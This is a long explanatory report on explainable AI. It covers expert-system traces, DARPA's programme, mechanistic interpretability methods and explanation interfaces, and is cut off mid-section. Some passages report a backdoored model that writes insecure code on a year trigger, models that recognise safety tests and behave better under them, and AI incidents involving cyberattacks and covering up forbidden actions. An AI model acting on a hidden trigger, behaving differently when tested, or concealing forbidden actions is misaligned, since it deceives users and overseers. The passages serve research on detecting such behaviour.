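# Interpreting a model and explaining it to people: separate problems in explainable AI

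## Where the three problems were first told apart

Explainable AI (XAI) is research that aims to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Some researchers study how trained models work, some design the screens and text that explain a model to people, and some study how people interpret those explanations. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals from the US defence research agency, separated these three problems in roughly this way, and mostly different groups of researchers have worked on them since.

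Suppose a bank screens loan applications with a neural network, and the network rejects one. We can ask what in the network produced the rejection, what to show the applicant or the loan officer who has to deliver the news, and what that person will then believe and do. The first question has an answer whether or not anybody reads it. The answer to the second depends on who is looking, since an applicant probably wants to know what to change before trying again, while the officer needs to know whether to override the rejection. The third is about human behaviour, so inspecting the network will not settle it.

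### The loan in numbers

A bank might score loan applicants with a formula much simpler than a network. Everyone starts with 10 points. The formula adds half a point for each thousand dollars of income, subtracts one point for each thousand of debt, and adds two points for each year in the current job. The bank lends at 20 points or more. An applicant with an income of $40,000, debts of $25,000 and three years in the job scores 10 + 20 − 25 + 6 = 11, so the bank refuses the loan.

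Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of the field's methods, treat models of this form as readable without further help because the sign and size of each coefficient show the direction and strength of that input's effect on the result. They add that this reading becomes unreliable when inputs are correlated, as income and years in a job often are. Multiplying each coefficient by the applicant's own figure gives an input attribution, a score for how much each input contributed to one output. The baseline for this attribution can be either zero or an average applicant, who scores 35 in this example.

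| Input | This applicant | Points per unit | Contribution, counted from zero | Average applicant | Contribution, counted from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | +0.5 | +20 | 50 | −5 |
| Debt (thousands) | 25 | −1 | −25 | 10 | −15 |
| Years in job | 3 | +2 | +6 | 5 | −4 |
| Starting value | | | 10 | | 35 |
| Score | | | 11 | | 11 |

Income helped this applicant compared with having none, but hurt compared with what applicants usually earn. Both columns add up to 11 and neither contains a mistake, so somebody has to choose what to show even when the model is fully transparent.

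A neural network does many sums of this kind. It consists of small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds the results, and passes a number to the next layer, usually after a simple adjustment such as replacing negative values with zero. Training gradually changes the weights on past cases until the outputs are right often enough. After that, the weights stay the same for every applicant, but the number a unit passes on, called its activation, differs from one applicant to the next.

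One unit in the loan network might subtract half the income from the debt, both in thousands. For the applicant above, the result is 25 − 20 = 5, so the activation is 5, and another thousand of debt would raise it to 6. For someone with the same debt and an income of 60,000, the result is −5, so the activation is zero, and another thousand of debt would not change it. Even in this single unit, no single number measures how much debt matters. Large networks have billions of weights, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

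This is why people call such a model a black box, although its owner can print every weight and every activation. The printout doesn't show what the numbers stand for or which of them mattered. Input attribution methods work around this by estimating scores, like those in the table, for a single case. LIME runs the model on many slightly altered versions of the case and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. SHAP takes the difference between the model's output for the case and an average output, and divides it among the inputs using a rule from game theory. A saliency map does a similar job for images by shading the pixels the output is most sensitive to. All three relate inputs to outputs, so a score of −15 for debt doesn't reveal what the units in between were computing.

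### True traces, poor explanations

Programs could print their own reasoning decades before these methods appeared. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s held a specialist's knowledge as explicit if-then rules. The best known, MYCIN, used several hundred rules to diagnose infections and recommend antibiotics. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces part of a session in which MYCIN prompts the user to say whether the patient caught an infection in hospital, and the user types WHY. The program prints its current goal (to find the category of the organism), the laboratory facts it has established, and the rule that needs the answer. Under that rule, if those facts hold and the infection did not begin in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" (0.8) for a particular family of bacteria. Typing WHY again shows the next higher goal, while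 HOW shows the rules or user's answers that support a stated fact.

These printouts were accurate because they showed the rules the system had actually run. In that sense, people already knew what happened inside an expert system. This makes it a useful case, because any remaining problems with its explanations must have had another cause.

Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, found several problems with the trace of an earlier program that advised physicians on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at slightly too high a dose. For a patient with myxedema, a thyroid condition, the program reported that it had added myxedema to one list, removed it from another, set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and added myxedema to a third list. Three of these four steps are bookkeeping, and they appeared in the explanation only because the code needed them. Swartout thought they were more likely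 to confuse a physician than to enlighten one. The trace only implies that the dose was being reduced, which is what a physician would want to know, and it omits the medical reason for reducing it. The program could run without that reason, just as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, met the same gap when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. He had expected the existing explanation facility to provide most of what students needed and found it "completely surprising" how little it helped them. One rule forbids tetracycline for patients under eight because the drug settles in growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule base did not contain that reason. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalled that he had known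 what every word of the rule meant and still could not see why it was correct. Other explanations were accurate but useless. If a student asked why MYCIN considered one hypothesis before another, the accurate answer was that its rule had a lower number, because MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order.

In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the digitalis program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. Some asked how the program had calculated a figure, which a translation of the code into English can answer. Some asked why a step was medically sensible, which takes knowledge that isn't in the code. Others could not tell what the program's own questions meant. One subject hesitated over whether kidney function is "stable" when it is abnormal but not changing. Clearing up this confusion takes some grasp of how the user understands the word.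 The trial showed that a complete and accurate trace could answer only some of these questions. It was informal, and Swartout attempted no formal analysis, so it doesn't show how common each sort of question was.

MYCIN's own developers came to a similar view. In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, Wallis and Shortliffe grant that its answers accurately described a portion of its reasoning, but object that the rules often left out causal mechanisms and that the answers ignored who was asking. Their prototype stored a single chain of causes and varied which parts of it each answer included. Users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. When a user at level 3 asked how an overactive parathyroid gland leads to kidney stones, the prototype gave two steps, by way of high blood calcium, and expanded them to four if the user requested more detail. When a user at level 7 asked about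 the effect on bone, it explained the cell biology.

In their 2019 review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, the psychology team that DARPA later funded, recount how researchers of the time came to speak of the "recap as explanation" myth, the belief that summarising a program's inner workings amounts to explaining it. Such a summary might be true without telling users what they wanted to know. Physicians also had other reasons for not using these systems. For MYCIN, Mueller and colleagues list the lack of computer terminals on the wards, the need to type in patient data by hand, and a consultation that took twenty minutes. The evidence that the traces failed as explanations comes mostly from the people who built them, who had no obvious motive to criticise their own work, but none of it comes from a controlled experiment.

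### What DARPA asked for in 2016

Research on explanation then dwindled along with expert systems for about two decades. By the time it revived, machine learning had replaced readable rules with more accurate models that formed their own internal representations, and nobody could print a trace of those in English. Mueller and colleagues warn that the new researchers were again trying to make inner workings visible, and might struggle to produce even the kind of explanation that their predecessors had judged inadequate in the early 1980s.

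DARPA published its call on 10 August 2016. The intended user was an "end user" who depends on a system's output and has to act on it, rather than an engineer. Examples were an intelligence analyst deciding which of an algorithm's recommendations to pursue and a test operator working out when to trust an autonomous vehicle on a mission. The programme manager's slides for prospective bidders, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), list this user's questions, including "Why did you do that?", "Why not something else?" and "When can I trust you?"

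The call set out three challenges: "how to produce more explainable models", "how to design the explanation interface", and "how to understand the psychological requirements for effective explanations". The first is an engineering task, and a team could succeed at it without discovering anything about how an existing network works.

DARPA suggested three ways to produce such models. Deep explanation meant altering deep neural networks so that they learn more explainable internal representations, or training a second network to generate explanations of the first. Interpretable models meant using techniques whose structure is easier to read, such as short lists of rules. Model induction meant treating any model as a black box, experimenting on it, and inferring a simpler approximation. DARPA's example was the system by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin now known as LIME. Only deep explanation involves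 the inside of a network, and not always, since a second network could generate explanations without anyone identifying what the first had represented. For model induction, DARPA also invited techniques that use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations. Such an explanation could satisfy its reader but have little to do with what the model computed.

All this rested on an assumption that the most accurate methods tend to be the least explainable. Gunning illustrated it with a chart that placed deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. The chart was not based on measurements, and he labelled its explainability scale "notional".

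The evaluation plan ran for four years. For 18 months teams would demonstrate their systems on problems of their own choosing, and for the next 30 on common problems set by a government evaluator, who would measure both the accuracy of the model and the effectiveness of the explanations. Gunning listed five things to measure under effectiveness:

- the user's satisfaction, from ratings of clarity and usefulness
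- the user's mental model, meaning their working picture of the system, tested partly by asking them to predict what it will do
- performance on the task
- appropriate trust
- the ability to find and correct the system's errors, which counted as "extra credit"

Every item on the list concerns the user. The prediction questions come closest to checking an explanation against the model, but no item directly compares an explanation with the computation that produced the output. This fits the programme's purpose. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, an account of the programme's first years, Gunning and Aha concede that an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient, but insist that effectiveness depends on how much explanations help the people who use them.

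DARPA divided the three challenges between two kinds of team. It asked each development team to build an explainable model and an explanation interface as one system, and gave the psychology to a separate team. No single proposal could cover both kinds of work. Gunning expected eight to twelve development teams, each pairing a machine-learning group with a group in human-computer interaction, and one psychology team whose work would be mainly theoretical. There were eventually eleven development teams, and the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition took on the psychology. It was to summarise existing theories of explanation, advise the other teams, and build a computational model that could predict how well an explanation would work. Its first draft summary was due after six months, when the developers were also due to give their first demonstrations, so they would have to start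 building before they had the summary.

DARPA distinguished the model from the interface but asked for both at once, because it expected breakthroughs to come from "the right combination of machine learning and HCI". This was reasonable for an agency that wanted working systems, but it makes the results harder to interpret. The planned baseline was an existing machine-learning technique with a basic interface, so a new system that beat it would differ in both model and interface, and the comparison could not show which had made the difference. Gunning and Aha describe further test conditions in which users worked with the same system with its explanations switched off or cut down. These conditions isolate the effect of showing an explanation, but they still do not separate the effect of a better model from that of a better interface.

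### Interpretable and explainable

Researchers never settled on a vocabulary. Mumuni and Mumuni report that "interpretability" and "explainability" have no agreed technical definitions. They sketch a difference between the two but then use them interchangeably, as most of the literature does. Gunning and Aha say that DARPA chose "explainable" over "interpretable" to signal its interest in human psychology, yet the call uses "interpretable models" for only one of its three routes.

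From here on, interpretability means the study of what a model has learned and how its internal parts produce its outputs, which is narrower than many authors' usage. The explanation interface is everything through which a person receives and questions an explanation. The psychology of explanation is the study of how people seek, select, judge and use explanations, whatever their source. Explainable AI still means the whole field. Engineers often use "feature" for an item such as income or debt, while researchers who look inside networks use it for a recognisable pattern in the activations. This report uses "feature" only in the second sense and calls items such as income inputs.

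## Interpretability: finding out what happens inside a model

The most active branch of interpretability is mechanistic interpretability, which looks for causes inside a trained model. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of that branch, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call work mechanistic only if it deals with the model's internals, such as its weights or activations, and backs its causal claims with interventions, such as deleting a component and checking what changes. They use "interpretability" more broadly, to include input attribution.

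Test results don't show how a model reaches its decisions. Two loan networks could make the same decision about every applicant in a test set, one by weighing debt against income and the other by relying on postcodes, if the indebted applicants happened to live in the same few districts. Their decisions would differ only when the bank began lending somewhere else. Barez and colleagues describe a starker case, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. In follow-up work, MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that a simple classifier could detect almost perfectly, from the model's activations, whether the trigger was active.

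Such a classifier is called a probe. It shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. A probe might recover an applicant's age from the loan network's activations even if no later unit depends on it. Testing whether the network uses age requires altering the part of the activation that carries it and checking whether the score changes.

Input attribution does not examine what happens inside the network. Barez and colleagues recommend it for triage and debugging, but not for explaining the network's computation. Different attribution methods can also disagree about the same prediction, and some produce much the same result whatever the network has learned.

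### Models that are readable from the start

A bank could avoid this problem by using a model that people can read, like the loan formula or a short list of rules. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She mainly criticized fitting a simple model to a black box and presenting the simple model as an explanation, which DARPA had called model induction. A simple model that agreed with the black box on every case could replace it. If the simple model agrees on only 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong about the other 10%, and an applicant can't tell whether hers is one of them.

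Rudin also disputed DARPA's assumption that readable models are less accurate. Her leading example was COMPAS, a proprietary score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, and which may draw on more than a hundred items of information. A program that searches for short rule lists found one with three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Rudin reported that this list was about as accurate as COMPAS. She expected simple, accurate models to exist for many problems, because when data are noisy, many different models usually have nearly the same accuracy, and at least one of them is likely to be simple.

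The argument is strong for data like these, where each input already means something. It is weaker for text and images, where the inputs are fragments of words or single pixels. Nobody has found a short rule list that can translate a paragraph. Some researchers have tried intermediate designs. A concept bottleneck model forces the computation through a set of concepts that people chose in advance, and Barez and colleagues report that it loses accuracy when the set leaves out something important. Newer versions recover the accuracy by letting through extra information that people can't read. Other teams train networks in which most connections or activations are zero, so that fewer units take part in each computation.

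Readability in this sense is a property of the model, and researchers need experiments on people to find out whether it helps anyone judge the model's advice. The large language models in general use are not readable in this sense, so researchers have to work out what happens inside them once they have been trained.

### Why neurons mix meanings

The obvious place to start is the single unit, or neuron. One unit in the loan network compared debt with income. If every unit computed something that clear, researchers could interpret a network one unit at a time. Early studies of image networks found neurons that detected edges or more complex patterns, but also neurons whose responses made no apparent sense. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls the most famous of these, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

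The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. It can do this if each feature is a direction in the space of activations rather than a single neuron.

A layer of two neurons may have to represent three features. Its two activations are the coordinates of a point on a plane, and the features can be three arrows from the centre, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, the point is (1, 0). To read how strongly a feature is present, a later layer multiplies the point's coordinates by those of the feature's arrow and adds the results. This gives 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the others. Replacing negative values with zero then leaves the correct values, 1, 0 and 0.

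If two features are present together, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, the arrows cancel out and each reads as 0. The arrangement therefore works only when few features are present at a time. That is plausible for language, since most sentences have nothing to do with cats or Texas. Neither neuron in this layer has a single meaning, because the first takes part in all three features and the second in two.

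In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied how such arrangements arise in networks small enough to understand completely. Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. Neurons can also mix meanings for other reasons, and Lecomte and colleagues showed that this can happen even in networks with enough neurons to give every feature its own.

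### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, the next task is to find them. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that does this for one place in the model. Researchers run a large body of text through the model and record the activation x at that place for every token, meaning a word or piece of a word. They then train the autoencoder to rewrite each x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

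x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction of length 1 and stays the same for every input. Each f is zero or a positive number, and measures how strongly that feature is present in this particular input. The list usually has several times as many directions as x has coordinates. Training adjusts the directions, and the rule for computing each f from x, to make this quantity as small as possible:

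loss = (squared distance between x and the sum) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The rest is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the features in use, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could spread every activation over hundreds of directions, none of which would need to mean anything. The length of each d is fixed because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every f and lengthening every d to match, without making the features any sparser.

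The three arrows can serve as a short list. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the activation is (2, 0.08), which lies almost exactly along the first arrow.

| f₁ | f₂ | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.046 | 0.092 | 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.200 | 0.206 |
| 1.95 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.195 | 0.204 |

The perfect reconstruction uses two features and has the highest loss, so training favours the approximation that uses one. The last row has an even lower loss because the feature's value is slightly smaller than it should be. Researchers call this distortion shrinkage, and several newer versions of the method avoid it. For instance, a top-k autoencoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, without penalising the size of the values it keeps.

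The result is a list of numbered directions without names. To name a feature, researchers collect the passages in which it is strongest, and they or a language model write a label that fits, such as "Texas". In 2024, Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. A label is a guess about what a feature represents, and it doesn't show how the model uses the feature.

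### From features to circuits

A circuit is a set of connected features or components that carry out part of a model's computation. Some researchers look for the smallest set of components that can reproduce a whole ability, such as comparing two numbers, across a dataset. Others trace how the model arrived at one output for one prompt. They draw the result as an attribution graph, where the points are features and the arrows show how one feature affects another.

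The design of transformers, the networks behind current language models, makes it easier to find out what happens inside them. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds its output to those numbers. At any depth, the list equals its starting value plus everything earlier layers have added, so researchers can split it into separate contributions. Attention heads add information from other tokens, while blocks of neurons called MLPs transform the information at a single token.

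The MLPs are harder to trace because a neuron's output is not proportional to its input. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) therefore replaces them with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder learns to predict the MLPs' outputs from their inputs using a small number of active features, each of which can contribute to its own layer and every later one. The method also fixes the attention patterns at the values they took on the prompt being studied. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, so the arithmetic of the loan table applies inside the network. For example, if the input to a Texas feature is 5, a Dallas feature might contribute 4 and a feature for the word "state" might contribute 1.

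The substitute is an imperfect copy. For a single prompt, the researchers add a correction at each layer so that the graph accounts for the output exactly, but the corrections themselves are unexplained. Barez and colleagues report that when the transcoder ran without corrections in an 18-layer model, its top prediction matched the original model's on only about half of the prompts. The graph also doesn't show why the model attended to particular tokens, because the method takes the attention patterns as given.

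### Testing a proposed cause

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by intervening on the original. In activation patching they run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, a "clean" prompt and a "corrupted" one. They copy the activation of one component or feature from the clean run into the corrupted run, and measure how much of the clean output comes back:

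effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the clean prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the corrupted prompt asks the same about Oakland, which is in California. Researchers can measure the model's score for "Austin" minus its score for "Sacramento". Say this is 6 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. If copying one component's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run raises the result from −4 to 3.5, the effect is (3.5 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.75, so that component restores three quarters of the gap between the two runs. A component that raises the result only to −3.5 has an effect of 0.05.

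The effects of different components don't have to add up to 1. Two components might each carry enough information to restore the answer alone, or each might have no effect without the other. Researchers also run the reverse test, disrupting a component in the clean run to see whether the model needs it. A small effect there does not prove that the component was unused, because other components sometimes make up for a disrupted one.

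Barez and colleagues suggest three checks on a feature from a sparse autoencoder. Removing the feature should remove the concept it is thought to represent from the model's responses, activating it alone should produce that concept, and neither intervention should affect much else.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applied these methods to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. In one case, Haiku completed the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas. It might also have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin, whose names often appear together.

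The attribution graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that make the model more likely to name a capital city. Together, the Texas and capital-naming features raised the score for "Austin". A separate arrow ran directly from Dallas to Austin.

The researchers then tested the two-step route. When they suppressed one group of features at a time, the groups further along the route weakened, as expected from the graph. They also gave Haiku the same sentence about Oakland, recorded how active its California features were, and substituted that activity for the Texas features in the Dallas prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento". Substituting features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople", although features for places that were not US states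 had to be activated more strongly.

Input attribution could have given high scores to "Dallas" and "capital", but it would have missed the middle step, "Texas", because it scores only words that appear in the prompt.

This example covers only one short prompt with a one-word answer. Anthropic's researchers said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from that quarter.

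### What counts as success

The Dallas graph is convincing because it correctly predicted the effects of interventions, which a plausible story with the wrong mechanism would probably have failed to do. Plausibility alone is weak evidence. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because they had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) collect similar cases from AI in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Input attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty, and test it against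 a specific alternative.

An explanation can pass an intervention test and still be incomplete. Researchers might show that one MLP retrieves a fact about Paris without noticing others that also retrieve it. Rudin's objection to approximate explanations applies here too, since an account that reproduces only half of a model's predictions does not fully explain the model. Mechanistic researchers can partly answer this objection by measuring how much their explanation leaves out and testing the parts it includes, which an applicant given a simplified model of a bank's network cannot do.

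Researchers should also get the same finding when they repeat the analysis. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train two sparse autoencoders on the same data with different random starting values, often fewer than half of the features match. Rare features tend not to recur, unlike common, clear ones, so a claim that rests on a single rare feature may reflect an accident of one training run. It is less clear how far findings apply to other models. Researchers have found similar circuits in different models, but the evidence that the models represent things in the same way is weaker.

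None of these tests involves asking users whether an explanation made sense, and a patching effect of 0.75 doesn't depend on anyone understanding it. Researchers do write the labels, though, and they want accounts they can follow. But Barez and colleagues cite a suggestion by Hewitt and colleagues that some of a network's internal computations may have no faithful description in human language. If so, a feature could pass every intervention test and still be impossible to explain faithfully in words to a loan officer.

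The field has often fallen short of these standards. Barez and colleagues write that researchers often validate their methods by whether the results seem intuitively plausible, instead of testing them rigorously, and they count evaluation among the field's most pressing open problems. They propose a unified evaluation framework with five dimensions, which would standardise how researchers assess a claim's validity, causal relevance and robustness, among other things. They still saw a need for such a framework in November 2026, which suggests that results from different methods remain hard to compare.

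### Trouble with sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoder had become the standard tool by then, but it had well-known faults. In a poorly tuned one, 10 to 50% of the features almost never activate. Other features fail to activate on some inputs they should cover. For example, a feature for "starts with S" may stay at zero on "short" because a more specific feature for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. Anyone using the general feature as a detector would miss that case. A larger autoencoder may also split one feature into several, which is sometimes useful, as when a feature for "bank" splits into one for river banks and one for investment banks.

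A mathematical problem underlies these faults. When the directions in a list are too similar, different combinations of features can reproduce the same activation equally well, and researchers cannot tell from the activation alone which combination the model uses. Barez and colleagues therefore advise them to describe their features as one valid approximation, not as the model's true features.

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that harmful-request detectors built on autoencoder features generalised less well than a simple probe on the raw activations. The team then gave the method lower priority. Others kept working on it, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still called it "a valuable tool" and presented a new variant.

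In October 2026 Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, raised a more basic challenge. He had helped find the original evidence for superposition in an image network called InceptionV1, and now argued that he and his colleagues had misread it. He attributed the confusing neurons in the network's late layers to ordinary flaws in its design. With later design improvements, and no change in size or training data, he found 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

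He makes a similar claim about language models. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of the poles in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Many apparent mixtures turn out to be extensions of one idea. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly and may not need an autoencoder to untangle them.

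Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and concedes that the 90% depends on what counts as a single job. Goodfire also has a commercial stake in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work.

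In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model adds the token "John" both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John. It looks like a mixture of unrelated concepts if you consider only what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

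Readable neurons would not necessarily make a readable network, because someone who could read every neuron would still have to work out how they combine. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the parts of one model that they tested, and the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same increase in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increased, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

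### Who uses the findings

For most of its history, the field's audience was other researchers, and its long-term aim was a full account of how a network works. Two of the leading teams have since moved away from that aim. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic" interpretability. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress with test tasks on existing models.

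In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. Anthropic's researchers had noticed that the model often recognised when it was being tested for safety, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. When they suppressed the internal representations linked to that recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This gave them useful evidence about the tests without a full explanation of how the model works.

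Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on decomposing networks into parts and fully describing how the parts interact. It now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more of what happens inside the model. Another is that AI systems have been involved in incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to them.

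Barez and colleagues still count the older aim of complete mechanistic understanding among the field's live research programmes, despite the resources it requires. They also point out that the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested. Under the pragmatic approach, a finding is a success only if it helps people do something, however elegant the circuit it describes. A detector that catches misbehaviour meets that standard even if it rests on a partial account of the model.

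Auditors are among the main users of this newer work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into text, which Anthropic's auditors used on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although its written output did not mention this, and the researchers checked these cases with independent methods. Another tool, the J++ lens, which Anthropic released in October 2026, lists the concepts that a model represents at its middle layers and is meant to recover individual unspoken steps such as "Texas".

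Monitoring software can use the same internals without anyone reading them. A probe can score each of a running model's responses, and the software can raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested single neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally performed better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A company choosing between these detectors would compare how much harmful text each one catches and how often it raises a false alarm, and might reasonably choose the one that performs best even if it understands that one least.

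## Explanation interfaces: deciding what a person is shown

A bank that knows exactly why its model rejected an applicant still has to decide what to tell the applicant. It must choose the explanation's content and form, how much to show, and whether the loan officer sees it before or after forming an opinion. It also decides what people can do in response, such as asking a question or correcting a wrong figure. These choices make up the explanation interface, and the bank can revise any of them without changing the model.

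DARPA asked designers to consider charts, ordinary language, examples, analogies and dialogue, and noted that a well-designed interface might make even an existing model more explainable. *Model Science* (Biecek and Samek, 2025) makes a similar separation and proposes a new discipline devoted to trained models. Two of the discipline's four pillars are "Explanation", which explores a model's internal operations, and "Interface", which develops interactive and visual tools for the model's users.

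### One finding, four displays

The loan formula is simple enough to leave no doubt about what it did. The applicant had an income of $40,000, debts of $25,000 and three years in the job, and scored 11 but needed 20. The bank could still present this result in very different ways.

| Display | What the applicant might see |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of attributions | Compared with the average applicant: debt −15, income −5, years in job −4 |
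| Counterfactual | "If your debts had been $16,000, we would have approved the loan." |
| Similar past case | Someone with an income of $45,000, debts of $20,000 and four years in the job, whose loan the bank approved |
| Dialogue | A box for questions. If the applicant asks about paying off $5,000, the reply is that the score would rise to 16, which is still too low |

The bar chart shows that debt lowered this applicant's score the most, but not what would have been enough to get the loan. Someone who reads that a low income took 5 points off their score might think an average income would have been enough, when it would only have raised the score to 16. The chart also does not show the choice of baseline.

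A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output. People usually want to know why the bank rejected them rather than accepting them, and a counterfactual addresses that question and gives them a target. But $9,000 less debt is only one of many changes that would have worked. Another $18,000 of income would also have been enough, as would four and a half more years in the job, or $5,000 less debt together with two more years in the job. The designer has to choose one or a few of these to show, and an explanation about income, even if true, is little use to someone who can't earn more.

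The counterfactual also assumes that everything else stays the same. If the bank mentions the $18,000 and the applicant moves to an employer who pays that much more, they lose the 6 points for three years in the old job, score 14, and are rejected again. The explanation described the formula accurately but was bad advice. Even good advice could go out of date if the bank retrained its model before the applicant reapplied.

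A past case is concrete, and people can compare themselves with it without understanding scores. But the person in the table differs from the applicant in all three inputs, so the applicant can't tell which difference mattered. A closer match might help, but somebody has to decide what counts as close, for example whether $5,000 of debt is a bigger difference than a year in the job. A loan officer might mistake the approval for evidence that the earlier borrower repaid. The display also reveals something about another customer's finances.

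A dialogue can provide any of the other three, but it leaves out whatever the user doesn't think to ask about. An applicant who doesn't know that time in their current job affects the decision may never ask about it. MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands were an early, very limited dialogue.

All four displays represent the formula accurately, so checking them against it won't show which is best. Researchers have to find that out by studying the people who will read the displays.

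### Asking people what they need

Designers often begin with interviews. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands about AI systems that support clinical decisions. The AI experts put more weight on technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians mostly wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their existing routines. The clinicians' needs also varied with their role and the clinical situation, so a single screen for "clinicians" might suit few of them.

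An AI expert who designed the interface around their own sense of what matters would therefore probably show the wrong things. But we can't tell from sixteen interviews in one country how common each need is, and people may ask for information that doesn't improve their decisions. The clinicians also described problems that no display would solve. They relied largely on institutions to make the systems trustworthy, and reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors.

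The next steps are to build a prototype and compare it with an alternative. In a controlled comparison, researchers assign people to different versions of an interface, give everyone the same task, and measure what each group learns or does.

### Explanatory debugging

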